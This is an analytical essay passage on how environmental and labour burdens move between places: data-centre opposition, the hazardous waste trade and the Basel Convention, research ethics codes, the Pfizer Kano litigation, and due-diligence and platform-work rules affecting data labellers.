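Americans have nevertheless become effective at opposing data centres. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in those three months (Fortune, 2026). In July, developers abandoned a 2,100-acre project beside a Civil War battlefield in Virginia, and New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year (S&P Global).

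These totals overstate the opposition's success because they count delayed projects together with defeated ones. The research firm Sightline had only nine cancelled projects in its database in February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) noted that an earlier Data Center Watch report listed several large projects as blocked or cancelled even though no local group opposed them.

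Poorer places appear to resist data centres more often than rich ones, contrary to the assumption behind the "path of least resistance". The data scientist Geoff Holtzman divided the tracts with current or proposed data centres into four groups by income. In the poorest group, 19% of projects met resistance, compared with 3.8% in the richest, according to Gadget Review's *Working-Class Neighborhoods Are Resisting Data Centers*. Developers cancelled 28.2% of the projects that met resistance and 5.2% of the others.

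If those cancellation rates were the same at every income level, about 10% of projects in the poorest group would fail and about 6% in the richest. But the poorest group includes tracts with median incomes of up to $72,000, which is far from destitute. Developers may also avoid proposing controversial projects in rich areas, leaving residents there with little to protest. The Cerrell report recommended this approach for waste burners.

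Opponents also get help from far away. Bove (2026) reports in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* that only 8% of people who oppose data centres live near one. National lawyers helped Boxtown's residents, which made them more formidable than their incomes would suggest.

### Where blocked projects go

Nobody seems to have systematically tracked where the blocked projects ended up. The one clue in Exponent's note is that in several cases a developer withdrew a plan and proposed a similar one nearby. Such a move may take a project a few miles from the nearest houses without taking it to a poorer population. Local groups had not opposed these projects, so the developers may have moved them for reasons other than opposition.

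The plans for 2026 to 2030 do not show a general shift towards poor areas either, but they do show a shift to the countryside, where land is plentiful and fewer people live close enough to suffer from noise or fumes. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues worry that small rural governments have fewer lawyers and planners to negotiate with a large company. A rural county may therefore get worse terms than a city, even if its residents are not especially poor.

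Some developers may be choosing places for their lax procedures. Paudel, an opponent writing for the Greenlining Institute, a Californian advocacy group, says the developers of a $10 billion data centre in Imperial County deliberately chose land outside any city to avoid lengthy environmental reviews. The county is a poor and mostly Hispanic desert area, but Paudel attributes the choice to the reviews rather than to who lives there.

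New York's moratorium offers a better test. If developers respond by filing more applications in neighbouring states, researchers can compare the counties that receive them with similar counties that do not. If the new sites match the rejected ones in land prices and power lines but have weaker planning offices or lower voter turnout, that would be good evidence that developers are moving projects to places where people are less able to resist.

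## Treaties, codes and laws that follow a burden across borders

New York's pause on large data centres doesn't cover Pennsylvania, so a developer can apply there instead. National rules have the same weakness. When industrialised countries tightened their environmental regulations in the late 1980s, disposing of hazardous waste there became much more expensive. Companies began exporting it to eastern Europe and developing countries, according to the United Nations' *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (2011).

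Governments and campaigners have since tried to make rules still apply when a burden moves abroad, using a treaty on waste, conditions on research grants, lawsuits in companies' home countries, and laws about people who work for a company's suppliers or through online platforms.

### The waste ships

In 1986 the cargo ship *Khian Sea* left Philadelphia with about 14,000 tons of ash from the city's rubbish incinerators. One country after another turned it away. In early 1988 the crew left some 4,000 tons on a beach in Haiti after describing it as fertiliser, and the rest disappeared at sea.

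Later that year Nigerians discovered thousands of drums of toxic waste, mostly from Italy, in the small port of Koko. A local man had let the exporters use his yard for about $100 a month. In *Hazardous Waste Trade, North and South*, Olsen and Princen describe how Nigeria and international environmental groups pressured Italy, and how the incident helped start treaty negotiations.

Italy agreed to take the drums back, but residents of Italian port cities protested against the ships that carried them, according to the Environment & Society Portal. The waste was no more dangerous in an Italian port than in Koko, but the Italians knew it was coming and could put pressure on their government before it arrived. In Koko, only the man who rented out his yard had been asked, and his neighbours were exposed to the risk but received none of the rent.

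### The Summers memo

Three years later an internal World Bank memo appeared to recommend such exports. Summers (1991), in *The Lawrence Summers Memo*, asked whether the bank, where he was chief economist, should encourage more dirty industries to move to less developed countries. He gave three reasons:

- One can measure the cost of pollution that makes people ill by the earnings they lose. The same pollution therefore costs least in the country with the lowest wages.
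- The first bit of pollution probably does little harm, so a clean place can take some at low cost. By this standard, thinly populated African countries were "vastly UNDER-polluted".
- People care more about a clean environment as they get richer and live longer. A small added risk of prostate cancer worries people less where many children die before they are five.

Suppose a town in a rich country would pay up to $100 to get rid of a ton of waste, and people in a poor country would accept it for as little as $20. If the town pays them $50 to take it, the town is $50 better off and the hosts are $30 better off. Neither side has to be politically weak for this to happen. The memo turns this economic explanation of where burdens go into a recommendation.

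Summers signed the memo but did not write it. Lant Pritchett, an economist on his staff, told Harvard Magazine (*Toxic Memo*, 2001) that the passage was an "ironic aside" in a seven-page criticism of a draft report, which had said that free trade would necessarily help the environment in developing countries. Pritchett believes that whoever leaked the passage removed the context to discredit Summers and the bank. Summers took responsibility for the memo and later called its basic sentiment "obviously all wrong".

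Greenpeace and Brazil's environment minister called for his resignation, according to Green Left's *World Bank official*. But Johnson's *Potential gains from trade in dirty industries* defends the argument as an ordinary case of gains from trade. People in poor countries die mainly of malnutrition, unsafe water and poor sanitation, so someone close to starving might sensibly take a better-paid job that exposes them to more pollution.

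In the most careful reply to the memo, the philosophers of economics Hausman and McPherson show that its technical case already contains moral premises, although the memo treats moral objections as an afterthought. The case assumes that whatever well-informed, rational people prefer makes them better off, and that one should adopt policies that make people better off. It also assumes that lost earnings are a good measure of harm, but a crippling injury is no smaller a misfortune for a low-paid worker than for a lawyer, even though the worker loses less money.

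They also object that total pollution may rise, because poor countries have less capacity to enforce controls. They add that the trade may be unfair if it exploits poverty that rich countries helped to cause, and that giving poor countries money alone might do more good than giving them money and waste.

The trade also benefits both sides only if the town pays the hosts. If the ton of waste moves for nothing, the town gains $100 and the hosts lose $20. Hausman and McPherson (2006), in *Pollution Transfers and School Vouchers*, point out that cost–benefit analysis would still favour the move, because the winners could compensate the losers even if they never do. Koko was close to this case, because the rent went to one man. That rent is no evidence of how much his neighbours would have wanted for living beside the drums. A low price is good evidence that people do not mind a burden only if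 they could have refused it.

### Prior informed consent

The Basel Convention, adopted in 1989 and in effect since 1992, gives that power of refusal to governments. Under its main rule, *prior informed consent*, a shipment of hazardous waste may leave only after the exporting country has notified the receiving country and any country on the route, and the receiving country has agreed in writing. The receiving country can also ban such imports altogether, and other members must respect the ban. Members may not trade hazardous waste with non-members unless they have a separate agreement.

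About 190 countries have joined the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* notes that the convention manages the waste trade but does not forbid it.

A consent requirement would probably have kept the drums out of Koko, since Nigeria's government was furious when it learned of them. The requirement helps less when a government wants the business. An official in the capital can approve a shipment that people in a distant port would have rejected, and the convention does not require anyone to ask them.

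Many developing countries therefore wanted a complete ban on waste from rich countries. Members adopted one in 1995, known as the Ban Amendment, but it did not come into force until 5 December 2019. It applies to members of the European Union, members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and Liechtenstein. These countries may not send hazardous waste to any country outside this list, whether for dumping or recycling, even if the receiving government consents.

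The ban binds only countries that have accepted it, and InforMEA lists 104 parties. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia had not accepted it when it took effect, according to Digital Watch's *Basel Ban Amendment becomes law*. The Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* says the amendment puts no duties on receiving states, although many have their own import bans.

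### Looking for an effect

Countries report their waste shipments under the convention only after they join, so these reports cannot show what joining changed. Kellenberg and Levinson (2013), in *Waste of Effort*, used customs records instead. They added up what 124 countries shipped to one another each year from 1988 to 2008 in 60 customs categories described as waste, scrap, slag, residue or ash. Traded waste grew from 45 million to 221 million tons between 1992 and 2008, so they asked whether it would have grown even faster without the treaty.

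They adapted the *gravity model*, which economists use to predict trade from the size of two economies and the distance between them. In simplified form, their strictest version is

ln X = E + I + P + bD

X is the tonnage one country ships to another in a given year. E covers everything about the exporter in that year, such as its income and environmental laws, and I does the same for the importer. P covers whatever is permanent about the pair, such as distance or a shared language. D is 1 if the shipment goes from a country that has accepted the ban to one outside the OECD and EU, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b therefore measures how such a pair's trade changed after the exporter accepted the ban.

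The table shows why the strict version matters. It gives the estimated difference in shipments from OECD and EU countries to the rest of the world when the exporting country had accepted the ban.

| What the model takes into account | Shipments |
|---|---|
| Income, distance, language and similar features | 33% lower |
| Everything about each country in each year | 33% lower |
| The same, plus everything permanent about each pair | about 15% lower, not statistically significant |

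The apparent success in the first two rows may not be due to the ban, since countries may have accepted it because they were already sending less waste to poorer countries. When the model compares each pair of countries with its own past, most of the difference disappears, and what remains could easily be chance. The simple averages don't suggest that the ban worked either. After exporters accepted it, their average yearly shipment to another OECD or EU country grew by 17,051 tons and their average yearly shipment elsewhere grew by 17,290 tons.

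Exporters could have evaded the ban by sending waste through an OECD country that had not accepted the ban. Kellenberg and Levinson looked for this rerouting and found no sign of it. Countries that accepted the ban sent a shrinking share of their waste to countries that could have passed it on.

Kellenberg and Levinson found one exception, in a narrower set of 20 categories that are almost entirely hazardous. Imports in these categories from OECD and EU countries were 44% lower after the poorer country had accepted the ban. It seems that the receiving country's decision had an effect even though the exporter's promise did not. They wonder why such a country needed a treaty, since it could have banned imports on its own.

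The study has important limits. Customs officers classify waste by type rather than by danger, so a crushed car counts as scrap metal whether or not anyone drained its oil and antifreeze. The totals therefore include a lot of harmless trade, which could hide a fall in the hazardous part. They also leave out smuggled waste. Nearly every country that traded waste had joined the convention itself, so there were few non-members to compare with. The data also end 11 years before the ban came into force, although many countries had already put it into their own law.

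The study also dropped pairs of countries in any year when they traded no waste, because zero has no logarithm. If the treaty completely ended the waste trade between two countries, the study would have missed the treaty's greatest success. The results are good evidence that the treaty did not slow the general growth in waste trade, but weaker evidence about whether it prevented another dumping like the one at Koko.

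### China closes its ports

China, acting alone, had a much larger effect when it refused foreign waste. It had imported waste since the 1980s as a cheap raw material for its factories. By 2016 it was taking more than 45% of the world's traded plastic and paper waste, much of it dirty or mixed with things nobody could recycle. In July 2017 the government announced a ban on importing most plastic, unsorted paper and several other kinds of waste, and the ban was in force by the start of 2018.

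Thakur's *Global Impact of a Unilateral Waste Trade Regulation* compares trade in the kinds of waste affected by China's import ban with trade in rubber and leather waste, which the ban did not cover. Worldwide shipments of the affected kinds fell by about a fifth. China's own imports of them were down by 54–64% in 2020.

Low-income countries' imports also fell at first, by 24–29% in 2017, but by 2020 they were 39–56% higher than Thakur estimates they would have been without the ban. Countries near China followed a similar pattern. CSIS's *The Basel Convention* also reports that waste flows to other Southeast Asian countries increased. These increases are clear evidence that the ban displaced waste to other countries.

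But part of the burden stayed with people in the exporting countries, because some American recycling plants stockpiled the waste, buried it or collected less of it. Thakur estimates that low-income countries avoided $83–375 million in harm up to 2020, because the early fall in imports outweighed the later rise. That estimate assumes harm of $4–18 per ton. Some researchers put the harm from plastic as high as $1,000 per ton, so the total depends heavily on how much of the later increase was plastic. The estimate is also little guide to what happens if imports stay high after 2020.

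The new destinations had low wages, ports, recycling businesses and weaker environmental enforcement than the exporters. They resemble site C in the invented table of costs, so the move does not show that exporters were looking for people who could not resist. The new hosts also objected to the waste, and Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and India all announced temporary restrictions.

In 2021 the Basel Convention extended prior informed consent to most mixed and dirty plastic waste. *Shift to intra-EU-OECD trade enhanced environmental benefits* compares plastic waste trade among 21 countries in the two years before and after the change. The share that moved between the EU and OECD countries in the study rose from 59% to 71%. This increase may have had other causes, since the study has no comparison group and the period includes the pandemic. The estimated environmental gain was also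 small, with climate benefits improving by 2%.

The European Union has gone further, banning exports of plastic waste to countries outside the OECD from 21 November 2026 until at least May 2029. According to the European Commission's *EU bans plastic waste exports to non-OECD countries* (2026), Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam together received 628,000 tonnes in 2025. Türkiye, the largest destination, received 510,000 tonnes and can keep importing it because it belongs to the OECD. If all the waste that went to those three Asian countries went to Türkiye instead, Türkiye's imports of EU plastic waste would more than double. The Commission evidently sees this risk, since it is monitoring exports to Türkiye.

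Some governments want to keep the trade. From May 2027 the EU will also stop sending other waste outside the OECD, except non-hazardous waste to countries that request it and show that they handle it safely. The Commission had received 32 such requests by September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens waste export rules as 32 nations under scrutiny* (2026). Unlike simple consent or a complete ban, this arrangement both lets a poor country choose to trade and checks whether its people would be safe.

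### The TRUST code

Research has no equivalent of the Basel Convention, but much of it depends on public money. In 2018 an EU-funded project led by Doris Schroeder published the TRUST code, 23 short rules for research partnerships between richer and poorer countries. San people from southern Africa and sex workers from Nairobi, whom outsiders had often studied, helped shape it.

The code requires researchers to choose questions that matter locally, involve local people from planning to publication, and obtain approval from an ethics committee in the host country where one exists. Researchers should not do anything in a poorer country that a richer one would prohibit or severely restrict. They can make exceptions for local conditions, such as a disease that does not occur in rich countries, but must justify them publicly.

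The European Commission applies the code to the research it funds, currently through Horizon Europe, a programme worth about €95 billion over seven years. Applicants must also confirm that anything they plan to do outside the EU would be allowed in at least one member state. Ethics experts review sensitive proposals and can demand changes. If researchers break the rules later, the Commission can cut or end the grant.

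Refusing money has the great advantage of working before anyone gets hurt. A funder can also make harm financially costly to those who cause it, even when the hosts cannot protest or do not know about the project.

The code binds only researchers who seek Commission funding. The newborn vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau had private and American funding, so a European university could take part without applying to the Commission. Even if it had applied, the researchers would probably have asked for an exception because Guinea-Bissau did not yet give the birth dose. The outcome would have depended on whether the reviewers accepted the local standard of care. Companies such as Meta, Uber and xAI can pay for their own projects. A researcher whom the Commission turns down may also find a less demanding sponsor, which would be another form of displacement.

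Nobody seems to have measured whether ethics dumping has become less common since 2018. That would be hard, because nobody counted it properly beforehand, and projects that researchers redesigned or never proposed leave little trace. The code also does little for data labellers, because it protects research participants, host communities and local researchers, and people who work for commercial labelling companies are usually none of these.

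### Pfizer in Kano

Injured people can also sue a foreign company in its own country. The best-known attempt in medical research arose from a 1996 drug trial in Kano, northern Nigeria. During a severe meningitis epidemic, the American company Pfizer sent a team to a hospital there to test Trovan, a new antibiotic. About 100 children received Trovan, and about 100 received ceftriaxone, an established drug.

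Eleven of the children died, five given Trovan and six given ceftriaxone, so Trovan appeared no worse than ceftriaxone. But the families said Pfizer had given too little ceftriaxone, which would have made Trovan look better. Pfizer said the dose was adequate.

The families also said nobody had told them the drug was experimental, or that the charity Médecins Sans Frontières was offering a proven treatment for free at the same hospital. Pfizer said it had the parents' spoken consent and the Nigerian government's approval. The Washington Post later reported that the letter recording the hospital's ethical approval was backdated.

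In 2001 families sued Pfizer in New York under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts for serious violations of international law. A judge dismissed the case, but in January 2009 a federal appeals court revived it by two votes to one. The majority relied on sources including the Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote after the trial of Nazi doctors, and an international treaty on civil rights. It concluded that nearly all countries forbid medical experiments on people who have not consented, and that this ban was clear enough for victims to sue. The dissenting judge did not think this rule of international law applied to private companies.

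The ruling meant that Pfizer might have to face a trial in the United States, though it did not decide whether the company had done anything wrong. Pfizer was also fighting cases that Nigerian authorities had brought in 2007, and in July 2009 it settled with Kano state for $75 million without admitting liability. Up to $35 million was for the participants, $30 million for health projects and $10 million for legal costs. In 2010 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Pfizer's appeal, and in 2011 the families who had sued in New York settled on confidential terms. That August, 15 years after the drug trial, four families whose children had died each received $175,000 from the settlement fund. By contrast, rules India introduced in 2013 require a sponsor to pay compensation for a death caused by its trial, whether or not anyone sues.

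The settlement shows that poor families can put pressure on a rich company if courts in its home country will hear their case. The effect of such cases on companies' choices is unknown, because nobody has compared where and how drug companies ran trials before and after the ruling.

American courts have since narrowed this route considerably. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the Alien Tort Statute does not normally cover events in other countries. In 2021 it rejected a claim against Nestlé and Cargill by men from Mali who said they had been enslaved as children on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast. The Court ruled that decisions made at an American headquarters were not enough to bring the case under the statute. Families like those in Kano would find it much harder to sue today.

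English courts have moved in the other direction. In 2019 Britain's Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the mining company Vedanta in London over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. A parent company may owe a duty of care to a subsidiary's neighbours if it takes a large enough part in running the operation.

Data labellers could make a similar argument about a client that writes the rules and supplies the software. But an outsourcing firm is not the client's subsidiary, and the largest clients are American. The Alien Tort Statute would hardly help with low pay or trauma, which are not among the few violations of international law it covers. Labellers could bring a negligence claim in California, but a judge there could decide that the case belongs in the country where they worked. Kenyan courts' willingness to hear claims against Meta is therefore more useful to workers in Nairobi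 than anything American law now offers.

### Making companies check their suppliers

*Due diligence* laws require a company to look for likely harm among its suppliers and try to prevent it, whereas a lawsuit usually comes after the injury. The table shows how far two of these laws, and two newer measures on platform work, apply to a data labeller who works for an outsourcing firm outside Europe.

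| Measure | Whom it binds | Does it reach the labeller? |
|---|---|---|
| French duty of vigilance (2017) | Companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide | Yes, if the outsourcing firm or its client is such a company |
| EU due diligence directive (from 2029) | Companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in sales, and foreign companies with that much in EU sales | Probably, through a large client |
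| EU platform work directive (2024) | Platforms that organise work done in the EU | No |
| ILO Convention No. 193 (2026) | Countries that ratify it | Only if the country ratifies it and a platform organises the work |

France passed its law four years after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom sewed clothes for European brands. A large French company must publish and carry out a plan that identifies serious risks to people and the environment in its operations, its subsidiaries, and the suppliers with which it has an established relationship. Unions and campaigners can ask a court to enforce this, and injured people can claim damages if they prove that the company's failure to comply caused their injury.

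The law is especially relevant to content moderation because Teleperformance, which owns the firm that moderates for Meta in Accra, is French. In this case the law applies to the outsourcing firm but not to Meta, its client, which is not French. In 2019 a French campaign group and an international union federation formally warned Teleperformance that its plan neglected workers in Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. In 2022 the company signed a worldwide agreement with the federation on the right to organise. The warning may have helped bring about the agreement, although the unions had also used other complaints and campaigns. The agreement did not prevent the problems that journalists found in Accra three years later.

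Courts have enforced the law slowly. The first full judgment came in December 2023, when a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan, including its checks on subcontractors. Companies publish longer plans, but there is no good measurement of whether the law has made suppliers' workers safer.

In 2024 the EU adopted a broader directive. It would have covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in sales, including foreign companies that sold that much in the EU. It also required every member state to let victims sue a company that had failed in its duties. After businesses and several governments complained about the cost, EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to raise the thresholds to those in the table, drop the common rule on lawsuits and delay the duties until July 2029.

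Meta sells far more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU, so it would have to look for serious risks to the people who moderate content and label data for it, wherever they live. Regulators could fine it if it didn't. But the moderators would have to rely on each country's ordinary law to get damages, so a regulator might collect a fine while they receive nothing. The original directive would have given them a clearer claim to damages.

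Both laws could also move the burden elsewhere, because the cheapest way for a company to remove a risk from its plan may be to leave the supplier where people have complained. The workers would then lose their jobs, and another firm might do the same work somewhere with fewer campaigners. To prevent this, regulators would have to ask what happened to the work after a company left, not just whether the company had dealt with the complaint.

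### Rules for platform work

The EU's platform work directive covers food couriers, drivers and people who do small online tasks. If the facts suggest that a platform controls somebody's work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also explain important automated decisions and let a human review them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is too early to measure its effect.

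The directive applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. It may help a woman in Spain who labels images at home for a Californian platform, but it will not help a woman in Kenya who does the same task for that platform. The directive could even give platforms a reason to send more tasks to Kenya, because it makes Europeans more expensive to hire. It would also have done little for Sama's staff in Nairobi, who already had employment contracts but struggled to hold Sama's client accountable.

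The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) binds only countries that ratify it, regardless of the vote at the ILO. It takes effect 12 months after two countries have ratified it, so it cannot come into force before the middle of 2027.

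The convention covers both employees and the self-employed. They must be able to leave a dangerous situation without undue consequences, get an explanation of important automated decisions, and use an effective process for settling disputes. De Stefano (2026) argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that an online worker should be able to stop viewing harmful content without losing work. That would be a major improvement for moderators. But De Stefano advised the workers' side in the negotiations, and governments may interpret the text more narrowly.

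Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of work the treaty addresses. The treaty defines a *digital labour platform* by its use of automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work that somebody has requested. This definition easily covers a website that assigns labelling tasks to freelancers, but it may not cover an outsourcing firm where managers hand out the work.

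Facebook's moderators were somewhere in between, because they worked in Sama's office but received the videos through Meta's software. Their lawyers could argue that Meta was the platform and Sama an *intermediary*, which the treaty defines to include firms in a subcontracting chain between a platform and a worker. Meta could answer that it was only a customer buying a service. The treaty does not settle this, and it also lets a country exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if covering them would cause serious problems.

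Each country has to apply the treaty to platforms and intermediaries that operate on its territory and to people who work there. If a country ratified it, people there who label images at home for a foreign firm would have rights under it, but the country's officials would struggle to enforce them. Under the treaty, the law of the place where the work is done should "preferably" apply, with allowance for exceptions and for the terms of the contract. De Stefano reads this together with the right to an effective remedy and concludes that a company should not be able to force a worker to sue in a distant country over a small sum, but national courts would have to agree.

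A country that permits intermediaries must decide which duties fall on the platform and which on the intermediary, and the treaty does not specify how. Kenya could therefore try to ratify it and still make the outsourcing firm alone responsible for workers' claims, as the bill Parliament approved in August does. Workers could object that a claim against a firm that is closing down, like Sama, is not an effective remedy.
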